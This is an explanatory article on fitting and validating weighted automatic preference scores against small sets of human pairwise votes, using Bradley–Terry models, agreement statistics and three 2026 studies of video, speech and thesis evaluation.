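# Calibrating automatic preference scores on small sets of human comparisons, and why the fitted weights change

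## Preference scores, human comparisons and fitted weights

Many different videos or essays can satisfy the same prompt, so developers of generative models often have no correct answer to score an output against. Instead, they show people two outputs for the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. Each annotator's choice between two outputs is called a pairwise judgment, or vote. Votes take time and money to collect, so many developers also use a preference proxy, an automatic score that predicts which of two outputs people would prefer. They check the proxy against a few hundred or a few thousand votes. If the proxy combines several aspects of quality, they often use votes to set each aspect's weight.

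Arena, a company that ranks AI models by its website visitors' votes, introduced such a proxy in July 2026 to rate new models while votes are still coming in (Arena, 2026). Arena says the proxy produces a ranking in under an hour instead of days. The company also controls the prompts, so it can compare models in a particular field.

The proxy's speed is of little use if it is biased towards one kind of output. Collecting more comparisons reduces random error but does not remove this bias. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) study one such bias, the tendency of language models to favour or disfavour their own outputs, in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Arena (2026) found that models acting as judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

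Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 comparisons on which Arena's users had already voted. The human votes were decisive for 23 pairs of systems. Two of the five models matched the human result on 22 of them. Judgments from a third, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, gave a statistically significant result for 14, and only seven of those matched the human one. A confidence interval around Luna's win rates would not have exposed the problem, because common practice, according to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), is to treat the judging model as perfectly accurate and count only sampling variation.

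### Kinds of preference proxy

A reward model is a neural network that developers train on votes until the preferred output of a pair tends to get the higher score. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for automatic judges, notes that the model scores each output separately, and the output with the higher score counts as the preferred one. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training with human feedback, Lambert lists the factors combined in that one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, but also the annotators' culture and the interface they used. Nobody can tell from the score which of these factors decided a given case.

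Developers can instead prompt a general-purpose language model to pick the better of the two outputs. Such a judge needs no training on votes and can explain its verdict. But the verdict may depend on which output comes first. When Han and Kim swapped the order, their five judges gave consistent verdicts on 78.5% to 89.4% of comparisons, depending on the judge.

A weighted sum combines separate scores on several criteria, such as prompt adherence or smooth motion. These scores may come from a judge model that answers questions about each criterion. The developer multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Equal weights give the plain average, or equal-weight score, which serves as the baseline. Fitted weights are those that best predict the human votes in a given dataset. Anyone can inspect the weights, see, for example, that adherence counts twice as much as smoothness, and ask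 whether it still would with other prompts, systems or annotators. A reward model may predict votes better, but it doesn't provide a weight for each criterion that people could examine in this way.

### From wins and losses to weights

The usual way to turn votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every system i a positive strength p_i and sets

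P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

A system of strength 2 beats a system of strength 1 two times in three. If β_i stands for the natural logarithm of p_i, the same model reads

P(i beats j) = σ(β_i − β_j), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. σ(0) is one half, and σ(x) approaches 1 as x grows. Only differences between the β values matter, so analysts fix the scale by convention. On the chess-style scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

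To estimate the strengths, analysts look for the values that make the observed votes most probable. At the solution, the wins that the model predicts for each system add up to the wins it actually had. A common algorithm starts from equal strengths and keeps replacing p_i with

W_i / Σ_j [n_ij / (p_i + p_j)],

where W_i is the number of votes system i won and n_ij the number of votes between i and j, until the values settle. Not every system has to meet every other, provided that chains of comparisons connect them all. A system that won every vote would get an infinite strength. Adding half a win in each direction to every pair that met, as Han and Kim do, keeps the estimates finite.

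The same formula applies to single outputs. Instead of a strength for each system, each output gets a score, and the probability that people prefer A is σ of A's score minus B's. If the score is a weighted sum of criteria, that difference is a weighted sum too:

P(A preferred) = σ(Σ_d w_d x_d).

Here x_d is the score difference on criterion d (output A's score minus output B's), and w_d is the weight on that criterion. There is no constant term, because swapping A and B must turn a probability of p into 1 − p, for example 0.57 into 0.43.

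Suppose the weights are 1.0 for adherence and 0.5 for smoothness. Output A scores 0.4 higher on adherence and 0.2 lower on smoothness. The weighted sum is 1.0 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.3, and σ(0.3) is 0.57, so the model predicts that 57% of votes will go to A.

In practice the developer knows the votes but not the weights, and has to estimate the weights from the votes. Each vote in the calibration set, the human-judged pairs set aside for fitting, receives a penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.55 for a vote for A and 0.85 for a vote for B. The developer chooses the weights that minimize the total penalty. This is ordinary logistic regression, and *Tournesol* (2021), which describes a public database of video comparisons, derives essentially the same penalty from the Bradley–Terry model.

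A weight of 1.0 means that one more point of adherence, with all other score differences unchanged, multiplies the odds of winning by e, about 2.7. The size of a weight therefore depends on the unit of the scores, and also on which other criteria are in the sum. If adherence and smoothness tend to rise together, it is hard to tell from the votes how much each contributes, and both weights become more uncertain.

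Fitted weights and equal weights also often pick the same winner. In the example, both put A ahead. If A leads by 0.2 on adherence, it loses under equal weights once its deficit on smoothness exceeds 0.2, and under the fitted weights once the deficit exceeds 0.4. The two scores therefore pick different winners only when the deficit is between 0.2 and 0.4. When one output is better on everything, both scores pick it.

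The probability in the formula refers to the population of people who might have judged the pair. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe a vote as one random draw from that population and stress that such a pair typically has no true label. If 57% of people prefer A, a vote for B is not a mistake. Their model also allows for careless annotators, who choose at random. If 80% of people prefer A but one vote in five is careless, A would be expected to get 74% of the votes. Careless votes move every probability towards one half, which shrinks all the fitted weights by roughly the same proportion.

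### Three meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibration" for three operations, and a proxy can be calibrated in one sense but not another. The calibration set is named after the operation just described, fitting weights to votes.

In statistics, a proxy is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among pairs where it predicts 0.57 for A, about 57% of votes should go to A. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Analysts sort predictions into bins, measure the gap between the average prediction and the observed share in each bin, and average those gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, also reflects how well a proxy separates clear cases from close ones.

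Calibration in this sense depends partly on the scale of the weights. Doubling both weights in the worked example raises the log-odds from 0.3 to 0.6 and the probability to 0.65, but A remains the predicted winner. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by a single number, chosen on held-out data, which changes the probabilities but not the predicted winners. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) applied it to the language model Gemma-2-9B. The expected calibration error fell from 0.129 to 0.083, while agreement with the majority label stayed at 80.7%. Their labels came from another language model given a range of personas, so the result illustrates the method but is not evidence about human voters. A developer who rescales the weights in a score to sum to 1 therefore keeps every predicted winner but loses the fitted probabilities.

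In the remaining sense, calibration means correcting the proxy's estimate of a win rate. Suppose the proxy judges 10,000 pairs and prefers system X in 58% of them. People have also voted on 500 of those pairs, where X wins 60% according to the proxy but 54% according to the votes. The proxy overstates X's win rate by 6 points on those 500 pairs, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 52%. This changes the estimated win rate without changing any weights or improving any individual prediction. The correction also carries the sampling error of only 500 votes, which limits how much human labour it can save. Han and Kim cite a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates, correcting for its bias still requires at least half as many human labels as evaluating without the judge.

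### Agreement between annotators

A proxy's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how well people predict each other's choices. Inter-annotator agreement is how often two annotators choose the same output of a pair. It is related to the agreement ceiling, the highest accuracy any proxy could reach against single votes. If 70% of people prefer output A, the best prediction is A, which is still wrong for 30% of votes.

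Two annotators who guess will still agree about half the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the observed disagreement, the share of vote pairs on the same item that differ. D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, the probability that two votes drawn at random from the whole dataset differ. Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

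Suppose two annotators each judge ten pairs. Both choose A on three pairs, both choose B on three, and they split on four. Agreement is 60%, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 0.4. Of the 20 votes, ten are for A and ten for B, so two votes drawn at random differ with probability 10/19, or 0.53. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.53, about 0.24.

Now suppose both annotators choose A on eight pairs and split on the other two. Agreement rises to 80%, but 18 of the 20 votes are for A, so the probability that two random votes differ, D_e, is only 0.19, and alpha is −0.06. Annotators who favored whatever was on the left could produce similar figures. When the developer shuffles left and right and annotators have no such habit, D_e is close to one half and alpha is close to twice the agreement minus one, so 65% agreement corresponds to an alpha of about 0.3. When a panel (the group of annotators who judge the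 same pair) has more than two members, the calculation uses every pair of votes within it.

Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction for two raters, based on how often each gives each answer, and researchers often apply it to a proxy and a human. Norman (2026) compared 21 judge models on several benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for chat models, kappa was 33 to 41 points below the raw agreement rate.

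### Single pairs and whole systems

Developers check a proxy against human judgments in two main ways. At the pair level, they take a held-out set of human-judged pairs, which were not used in fitting, and count how often the proxy's choice matches the annotator's. At the system level, they add up the results for each system, rank the systems once by proxy and once by human votes, and compute a rank correlation. Kendall's τ, for instance, is the share of system pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

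An automatic score can match human judgments much more closely when ranking systems overall than when judging individual cases. *WorldJen* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) fitted weights that ranked six video models in the same order as the human votes, but the weights predicted only 62.6% of held-out votes. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic score for research reports with expert rankings. On cases where the experts agreed, τ was 0.36 for individual questions and 1.00 across systems, after one system was left out.

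Averaging is the main reason a proxy that often disagrees with individual votes can still rank systems correctly. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y in 60% of comparisons, and a proxy matches any single vote with probability 0.63, whichever system the vote favoured. The proxy then scores X higher in 0.6 × 0.63 + 0.4 × 0.37, or about 53%, of comparisons. X's share falls from ten points above one half to about three, but because it stays above one half, the proxy will rank X first given enough comparisons.

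The argument fails when the proxy's errors favour one system. If the proxy matches 55% of the votes for X and 75% of the votes for Y, its overall accuracy is still 63%, but it scores X higher in only 43% of comparisons, which reverses the ranking. A proxy with modest accuracy on single votes can therefore produce either a perfect ranking or a wrong one.

Both cases occur in Han and Kim's data. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30 with individual votes but ranked the nine systems almost as people did, with a τ of 0.89. Claude Opus 5.5 had a kappa of 0.20 and a τ of 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a τ of 0.17. Han and Kim had preregistered the hypothesis that the median τ would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. With only nine systems, a few pairs can change τ a lot. Putting four more of the 36 pairs in the wrong order lowers it from 0.89 to 0.67.

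Gera, Boni and colleagues argue in *JuStRank* (2024) that checks on individual responses overlook factors that affect system rankings. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) compared ways to judge search results automatically. Pairwise preferences came closest to the human labels, but they agreed less well with the established ranking of systems than some other methods did.

Each figure also depends on which outputs the developer compares. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, an automatic judge's scores matched 72.4% of decisive human choices. When the two outputs' scores differed by less than two points, agreement fell to 46.7%, no better than chance. The same proxy will look more accurate on a test set full of pairs in which one output is clearly better. Rank correlations have the same weakness. According to *The Progress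 Illusion* (2025), an evaluator can have a high overall correlation but rank systems well only within a certain range of capability.

Held-out votes are a stronger and more direct test of fitted weights than the system-level check. If one system has a higher average than another on every criterion, any set of positive weights ranks it higher, including equal weights and random ones. A perfect rank correlation among such systems is therefore no evidence for the particular weights that produced it. The informative held-out votes come from pairs where one output scores higher on some criteria and the other scores higher on others.

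## Three validation studies and where their weights came from

Three studies from May to September 2026 used different methods to set the weights for combining several criteria into one score. Inbasekar and colleagues fitted the weights in WorldJen, a video benchmark from the company moonmath.ai, to people's votes. Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, asked university supervisors how much each criterion should count. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *SPEECHCRITIC*, gave all their criteria for speech recordings the same weight and checked whether a more flexible model predicted listeners' choices better.

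Inbasekar and colleagues published WorldJen's weights with the annotator instructions and the scores behind them, so readers can check how much can be learned from the weights.

### The votes behind WorldJen

Inbasekar and colleagues took 50 prompts from a pool of 3,754. Users of video generators had written the prompts, and a language model had added more demanding detail. Six video models each made one clip per prompt, which gave 15 pairs of clips per prompt and 750 in total. Annotators saw the two clips side by side, without model names and in random left–right order. They had to wait at least ten seconds before choosing one, even if they saw no difference, and mark it as much, clearly or slightly better.

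Seven people cast 2,696 votes. Three of them judged all 750 pairs: a co-author of the paper and two outsiders, one from mathematics and one from the social sciences. The other four judged between 50 and 150 pairs each. The first three cast 83% of the votes, so weights fitted to these votes mostly reflect their preferences.

Two annotators chose the same clip 66.9% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.273, somewhat below the 0.34 expected at this rate of agreement if both answers were equally common. The co-author judged all 750 pairs twice, using a different account the second time, and made the same choice on 673 of them (89.7%). These rates put the agreement ceiling well below 100%.

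Inbasekar and colleagues acknowledge that annotators close to the project could bring unconscious bias, but argue that hiding the model names made it infeasible to favour a particular model. This is a good defence of the ranking but a weaker one of the weights, because a co-author can still judge clips by the same ideas of quality that shaped the benchmark.

### From votes to weights

The automatic scores came from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each prompt, a language model wrote ten questions on each applicable criterion, out of 16. Gemini answered each question on a scale from 1 to 5, using frames from the clip. The mean of the ten answers was the clip's score on that criterion. Scoring the 300 clips required 47,160 answers. Each pair of clips had up to 16 score differences.

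Inbasekar and colleagues used 30 prompts, with 1,653 votes, as the calibration set. The other 20 prompts, with 1,043 votes, were the held-out set. The fit was a logistic regression on the score differences with a few additions. It looks for the weights that minimize

Σ_i c_i · (−log P_i) + λ Σ_d w_d², with every w_d ≥ 0.

P_i is the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice in vote i. The multiplier c_i is 3 if the annotator marked the chosen clip as much better, 2 for clearly better and 1 for slightly better. The term with λ is a ridge penalty, which grows with the square of each weight. It pulls all the weights towards zero, so chance patterns in the votes are less likely to produce extreme values. They tried six penalty strengths and kept the one that best predicted calibration votes left out of the fit. The condition w_d ≥ 0 ensures that a higher score on a criterion never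 counts against a clip. Finally, they rescaled the weights to sum to 1.

| Group | Fitted weights | Group total | Total under equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction adherence | Semantic adherence 0.264; semantic drift 0.126; spatial relationship 0 | 0.390 | 0.188 |
| Aesthetic quality | Composition and framing 0.130; colour harmony 0.082; structural gestalt 0.054; lighting 0.053 | 0.319 | 0.250 |
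| Motion and stability | Subject consistency 0.091; motion smoothness 0.074; inertial consistency 0.054; temporal flickering 0.014; scene consistency 0 | 0.233 | 0.313 |
| Logic and physics | Physical mechanics 0.058; object permanence 0; human fidelity 0; dynamic degree 0 | 0.058 | 0.250 |

Semantic adherence, which has the largest weight, measures whether the clip contains what the prompt specifies. A clip with semantic drift follows the prompt at first, then departs from it. Structural gestalt measures whether everything in the picture looks like it belongs to the same world, and dynamic degree measures how much real movement there is.

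A criterion's effect on the result depends on both its weight and how much the scores for it vary. Semantic drift has more than twice the weight of physical mechanics, but the six models' average scores differ by at most 0.22 points for drift and 0.72 points for physical mechanics. As a result, each of the two criteria adds about 0.03 points to the best model's lead over the worst.

The confidence labels gave annotators who readily called a difference large more influence over the weights. The co-author marked 56.5% of choices as "much better" and the mathematician only 5.2%. The co-author's votes had an average multiplier of 2.4 and the mathematician's 1.7, a difference of about 40%. Inbasekar and colleagues consider this harmless because the multipliers apply to votes and not to people, but the difference in influence remains.

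### The five zeros

Five criteria have a weight of zero: scene consistency, object permanence, human fidelity, dynamic degree and spatial relationship. Inbasekar and colleagues explain in a note to their list of weights that these criteria had negative coefficients, which they clipped to zero. A negative coefficient for human fidelity, for example, means that when two clips had equal scores on everything else, the one whose people looked more convincing tended to lose. Such coefficients arise easily when criteria are correlated.

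A fitted weight of zero on human fidelity doesn't prove that annotators ignored distorted faces or extra fingers. This criterion separates the best model from the worst more than any other. Veo 3.1 Fast averages 4.15 on it and Wan 2.1 averages 2.94. The weight was also fitted on less evidence, because 13 of the 50 prompts have no people in them.

Inbasekar and colleagues agree that a zero does not make a criterion irrelevant, but they also say that the five had no statistically significant signal beyond the other criteria. The zeros come from the fit's constraint, which turns any negative coefficient into zero whether the estimate is precise or very uncertain, and not from a significance test. The researchers refitted the weights with a different penalty and got the same five zeros, which makes it less likely that the choice of penalty caused them. But the refit used the same votes and scores,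 so it cannot show whether different votes would give the same zeros.

### What the ranking can test

The correct ranking of the six models, on the 20 held-out prompts, is the main result that Inbasekar and colleagues report for the fitted score. The plain average of Gemini's scores on the same prompts gives the same order:

| Model | Human rating (50 prompts) | Fitted score (20 prompts) | Plain average (20 prompts) |
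|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1614 | 4.229 | 4.28 |
| Kling v2.6 Pro | 1572 | 4.124 | 4.21 |
| Wan v2.2 A14B | 1518 | 4.063 | 4.09 |
| LTX-2 | 1479 | 3.959 | 4.08 |
| Hunyuan v1.5 | 1462 | 3.771 | 3.92 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 1355 | 3.705 | 3.74 |

The fitted score also includes a 4% to 6% discount for models whose clips got very uneven answers to the ten questions on a criterion. Removing the discount does not change the order of the models.

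Equal weights also reproduce the human ranking in the benchmark's main result. Inbasekar and colleagues average each clip's criterion scores without weights, record which model's clip scores higher on each of the 50 prompts, and rank the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to those wins. The match with the human ranking is evidence that Gemini's scores are useful, but it does not test the fitted weights.

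These six models are also easy to rank with almost any weights. In five of the 15 pairs of models, one model has the higher average on all 16 criteria, so no set of positive weights could reverse their order. The models also fall into three tiers, with two at the top, three in the middle and one at the bottom. For the benchmark's main result, Inbasekar and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0014, or one in 720, which is the chance that a random ordering of six models would match the human one exactly. But a score that separated the tiers correctly and ordered the models within each tier at random would match the human ordering one time in 12.

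The weights do change the order of one pair. Over all 50 prompts, the plain averages put LTX-2 slightly ahead of Wan v2.2, by 4.10 to 4.07. Applying the fitted weights to the averages for each criterion puts Wan v2.2 ahead, as people did, mainly because it scores higher on semantic adherence. This is weak evidence for the fit, because 30 of the 50 prompts were used in the fitting and Inbasekar and colleagues regard the two models as tied. When they ran Gemini a second time, the plain averages also put Wan v2.2 ahead.

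### What the held-out votes can test

The fitted weights correctly predicted 62.6% of the 1,043 held-out votes. When Inbasekar and colleagues repeatedly left out a fifth of the calibration set and predicted it from the rest, accuracy was 64.4%. The small drop suggests that the weights did not depend heavily on the particular calibration prompts. The researchers compare the 62.6% with the 50% expected from guessing, but testing whether the fitting helped would require the accuracy of the equal-weight score on the same votes. If equal weights also reached 62%, the fitting would have added almost nothing.

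Always choosing the clip from the model with the higher human rating, without looking at either clip, would match about 65% of the votes if the Bradley–Terry ratings describe the votes well. This rule couldn't serve as a proxy, because it needs the ratings that the proxy is supposed to provide. But it shows that a score could reach 62.6% by reflecting which models are better in general, without being able to tell which of two clips suits a particular prompt. Accuracy on pairs of closely rated models, such as LTX-2 and Hunyuan v1.5, would be more informative.

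The held-out set tests the weights only on new prompts, because the six models, seven annotators, instructions and judge were the same as in the calibration set. If the co-author has unusual taste, for example, the held-out votes reflect it too, so weights that capture that taste will match those votes better.

Inbasekar and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the weights, and their 1,653 votes contain less information about the 16 weights than votes on 1,653 independent pairs would. The votes cover 450 pairs, and each pair has a single set of score differences however many people judge it. These sets are not all independent, because the differences between clips A and B and between B and C determine the differences between A and C. Six clips therefore give only five independent sets of differences per prompt, or 150 for the 30 prompts.

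One way to get intervals would be to draw 30 prompts at random from the 30, allowing repeats, refit the weights, and repeat this many times. The spread of each weight across the refits would show how much it depends on the choice of prompts. Inbasekar and colleagues resampled prompts this way for the ratings based on Gemini's scores and found uncertainties of about 55 to 70 points in either direction. For the human ratings, they resampled votes instead of prompts, so the uncertainty of only about 20 points leaves out the effect of choosing different prompts.

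Inbasekar and colleagues acknowledge that the weights cannot be interpreted meaningfully, because they depend strongly on the kind of survey. They say they use the weights only as an intermediate step towards the score. This is reasonable, but fitting the weights adds little, since equal weights already give the same ranking.

### The same votes with another judge

Inbasekar and colleagues also repeated the scoring with Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download and run. They kept the same clips, questions and votes on the 30 calibration prompts, and refitted the weights to Gemma's scores. The new fitted score ranked the six models in the same order as the old one, and its range was nearly the same, 3.68 to 4.19 instead of 3.71 to 4.23.

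Here the fitting may have improved the ranking. With equal weights, Gemma's scores put each model in the right tier but got the order within the tiers wrong, and their rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.77. The refitted score reproduced the human order exactly. But the improvement is hard to judge, because most of it concerns the three middle models, which the human votes barely separate. The equal-weight ranking also covers all 50 prompts, while the refitted scores appear to cover only the 20 held-out ones.

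The matching order does not show that the weights stayed the same, because these six models are so easy to rank. The weights may well have changed, because the two judges scored the criteria differently. Gemma's scores were much lower than Gemini's for scene consistency, by 0.92 points on average, and slightly higher for flickering. The two judges' rankings of the models were statistically significantly correlated on only half of the 16 criteria.

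A third judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the clips for the 20 held-out prompts. Claude and Gemini ranked the models very similarly on semantic adherence, with a correlation of 0.94. On composition and framing, the criterion with the second-largest weight, the correlation was −0.03. So the weight of 0.130 applies to composition as Gemini scores it, and may not suit Claude's scores or measure how much people care about composition.

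### The weights beside the instructions

Before voting, annotators read a page of instructions in which Inbasekar and colleagues told them to judge faithfulness to the prompt, "not visual polish". They were to put the core action and its physics first, then the characters, then the background, and to ignore any flaw that both clips shared. In the example on the page, one clip shows a basketball player who moves smoothly but passes through the rim, while the other flickers slightly but shows a successful dunk. Annotators were to choose the second clip.

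The definitions of the confidence labels also emphasized the prompt, since "much better" was for cases where one clip succeeds and the other fails on a core element of it. The fit counted these votes three times as much as marginal ones, so the instructions could affect the weights through the multipliers as well as through the choices.

Some of the weights are consistent with annotators following these instructions. The adherence criteria received 0.39 of the total, twice their share under equal weights, and flickering received 0.014. Others look wrong. The aesthetic criteria received 0.32, although the instructions told people to disregard polish. Logic and physics received only 0.06, although physics was supposed to come first. Including inertial consistency, a criterion about momentum from the motion group, raises the weight on physics only to 0.11. The instructions describe the player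 passing through the rim as a failure of object permanence, but object permanence received a weight of zero.

Annotators may have favored good-looking clips despite what they had read, or they may have followed the instructions but worked from an incomplete version of the task. The screen showed a short summary of the prompt, and the full text appeared only when an annotator moved the pointer over it. Much of the detail about weight, momentum and collisions was in the full text, because the language model had added it to make the prompts harder. Gemini's questions were also drawn from the full text.

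The weights may also reflect how Gemini received the clips. For seven criteria, including semantic adherence, semantic drift and all four aesthetic ones, Inbasekar and colleagues gave it 32 frames spread over the whole clip. For five others, including physical mechanics, human fidelity and flickering, they gave it about 12 frames from roughly the first two seconds. The annotators watched the whole clip, so if a ball started to float in the fourth second, the clip could lose votes without lowering its physics score. The seven criteria scored on the whole clip hold 0.71 of the total weight, and the five scored on the opening seconds hold 0.20. Criteria whose scores miss part of what people saw will tend to predict votes less well and get smaller weights, however much people care about them.

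The criteria also overlap. A failed dunk violates physics, but it also means the clip does not show what the prompt asked for. Votes that annotators based on physics may therefore have raised the fitted weight for semantic adherence. Because everyone read the same instructions, the study cannot distinguish between these explanations or show how the instructions affected the weights. To find out, researchers would have to give different instructions to people judging the same pairs and compare the resulting weights.

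### Equal weights on human judgments

WorldJen's weights reflect both what people care about and how well a judge model measures it. The data from Huo and colleagues, most of whom work at Netflix, largely avoid the effect of the judge model because listeners judged the criteria themselves. For each comparison, they heard an English recording and two Japanese versions of it. Most of the Japanese versions in the study were synthetic. Listeners first chose the better version overall, with no option for a tie. They then answered A, B or tie on each of five criteria: match with the original speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio defects. Twenty native speakers of Japanese took part, and normally three judged each pair.

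To calculate the equal-weight score, Huo and colleagues subtracted the votes for B from the votes for A on each criterion, divided by the number of listeners, and added up the five results. If all three listeners preferred A on emotion, two preferred B on timing while the third heard no difference, and the other three criteria were tied, the sum is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 and the score favours A. They then converted the sum into a probability using a logistic regression with the sum as its only input.

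Huo and colleagues found that the equally weighted sum predicted the majority's overall choice with 93.0% accuracy on 302 pairs left out of the fit. A more flexible model, with separate coefficients for each criterion and for how often listeners called it a tie, reached 92.1%. The difference is three pairs, so it does not show that equal weights are better. But the extra coefficients brought no visible benefit, and the flexible model's predicted probabilities were slightly worse by both log loss and Brier score.

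The criteria had unequal influence despite their equal weights, because a tie adds nothing to the sum and some criteria produced far more ties than others. In a separate set of 290 test pairs, the majority heard no difference in audio defects in 88% of pairs, compared with 25% for emotion. Emotion therefore affected many more of the results than audio defects did. A developer who used detailed numerical scores instead of votes would lose this effect, since small differences that listeners can't hear would also count.

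The 93.0% is much higher than WorldJen's 62.6%, but the two figures measure different things. Huo and colleagues predicted the majority choice of three people, which is less erratic than a single vote. More importantly, the same people chose an overall winner and then voted on each criterion, and someone who has just chosen A has a reason to find A better on emotion or timing too. The instructions asked listeners to judge each criterion independently and told them that the overall winner could lose on some criteria, but we can't tell how well this worked. Huo and colleagues say the result does not prove that listeners choose by adding up the criteria.

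The result was weaker in Spanish, where the equal-weight sum predicted 82.6% of majority choices on 293 pairs. Panels of three listeners were also unanimous less often, on about 48% of the Spanish pairs compared with 60% of the Japanese pairs. When a majority is only two to one, replacing one listener could have reversed it, and no weighting of the criteria can reliably predict the outcome.

To test how stable such majorities are, Huo and colleagues had all 20 listeners judge 30 of the Japanese pairs. They report only that 14 of these pairs belong to the test set and that at least 80% of the listeners agreed on ten of the 14, not how often the majority of three would have matched the majority of 20. If 16 of the 20 listeners prefer A, three of them drawn at random will have a majority for A about 91% of the time. If only 12 prefer A, the figure is about 66%. The check therefore suggests that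 panels of three are fairly reliable for most of these 14 pairs and unreliable for some, but 14 pairs are too few to estimate a general rate.

### Weights that people state

Developers can also ask people directly how much each criterion should count. Gursahaney and colleagues did this for RubiSCoT, a system that uses a language model to grade university theses. It scores 35 criteria across five parts of a thesis, from the introduction to the conclusion, and combines them into a score for each part. The developers had set the default weights using their own expert judgment. In a March 2026 survey, 84 thesis supervisors divided 100% among the criteria for each part, so giving more to one criterion meant giving less to others.

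The supervisors' average weights differed from the defaults by 4.3 percentage points per criterion. This is substantial, since each part has seven criteria on average and a typical weight is therefore about 14%. The largest gap was in the introduction, where the default weight for placing the thesis in its academic field was 16 points higher than the supervisors' weight. Supervisors cared more about how students framed the problem and whether their sources were relevant.

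Gursahaney and colleagues then applied the stated weights to 80 theses that supervisors had already graded. For each part of a thesis, they calculated the gap between the system's score and the supervisor's score as a percentage of the supervisor's. The average gap was 11.18% with the default weights and 11.16% with the supervisors' average weights. They also tried separate weights for bachelor's and master's theses (11.28%), for technical and non-technical subjects (11.07%), and for all four combinations of level and subject (10.85%).

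Even the best of these results was not a statistically significant improvement on the defaults (p = 0.458). The test was also somewhat biased toward finding an improvement, since the alternative tested had already been picked as the best of four. On the 70 theses with two supervisors, the supervisors' scores differed by only 4.44%. Asking supervisors for their weights thus closed very little of the gap between the system's scores and theirs.

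The gap for the literature review grew under all four alternative sets of weights, from 11.96% to between 12.14% and 12.78%. This was one of the two parts where the stated weights differed most from the defaults, so new weights should have helped there if wrong weights were the main problem.

The weights supervisors stated in the survey may be inaccurate, because people may not know how they weigh criteria when they grade, or may report what they think they ought to value. The study also did not match the surveyed supervisors to those who had graded the theses. Gursahaney and colleagues did not fit any weights to the grades, so their result does not show whether fitted weights would have done better than stated ones.

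### Better weights or better scores

New weights often change so little because their effect depends on how far apart the criterion scores are. Suppose a thesis gets 80 points on one criterion and 70 on another. Moving 16 percentage points of weight from the first to the second, as much as the largest change in the survey, lowers the combined score by only 1.6 points. If both criteria get 75, the move changes nothing. Gursahaney and colleagues suggest that future work should examine whether the system's criterion scores are too similar for weights to matter. New weights also cannot correct a system that grades too strictly or too generously across the board. If it scores every criterion 10% too low, any weighted average will be 10% too low.

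Differences between the underlying scores can matter more than fitting the weights. Inbasekar and colleagues ran VBench, an older video benchmark, on the same 300 clips. VBench uses specialized tools to measure qualities such as smoothness and image quality. Their version gave six of its seven criteria the same weight and the seventh half as much. It ordered 11 of the 15 pairs of models as people did, while Gemini's scores with equal weights matched people on all 15. Neither ranking used weights fitted to these votes, so fitting cannot explain the difference. With only six models, though, the order of a few pairs could easily change.

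Better scores on the criteria do not guarantee a better overall choice either. Huo and colleagues used their human labels to improve how Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the five speech criteria. They chose acoustic measurements that had predicted listeners' answers, such as recording length for timing, converted them into probabilities, and gave these to the model as hints. On 272 test pairs, the model's agreement with listeners on the criteria rose from 42.3 to 48.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, while its accuracy on the overall choice went from 71.3% to 69.9%. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of seven points to a gain of four, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement of a few points.

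## What a few hundred comparisons can establish in theory

Wide intervals like this one are normal for tests on a few hundred pairs. If a proxy matches the human choice on a share p of n independent pairs, the standard error of p is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors in either direction. A proxy that matches 70% of 200 votes, with one vote on each pair, has a standard error of 3.2 points, so its true agreement rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 64% and 76%. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs.

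Comparing two proxies on the same pairs is more precise, because only the pairs on which they pick different winners matter. Suppose fitted weights and equal weights pick different winners on 20 of the 200 pairs. If the fitted weights are right on 15 of the 20, they lead by ten pairs, or five points. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time. If they are right on 14, they lead by four points, and the probability rises to 12%. With 200 pairs, a developer might detect a five-point gain from fitting but would usually miss a gain of one or two points.

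### Votes on the same pair or prompt

These formulas assume independent votes. If five people vote on one pair and the proxy has picked the less popular output, it will probably miss most of the five votes at once. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of votes by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of votes in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the proxy's success on one vote and on another vote in the same group.

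Suppose 90% of people agree with a proxy's choice on half of the pairs and 50% agree on the other half. Average agreement is then 70%, and ρ is 0.19. If five people vote on each of 200 pairs, the divisor is 1.76, so the 1,000 votes give about the same precision as 570 independent ones. Even if everyone in the population voted on these 200 pairs, the standard error would only fall from 1.9 points to 1.4, because a different 200 pairs might include more of those with 50% agreement.

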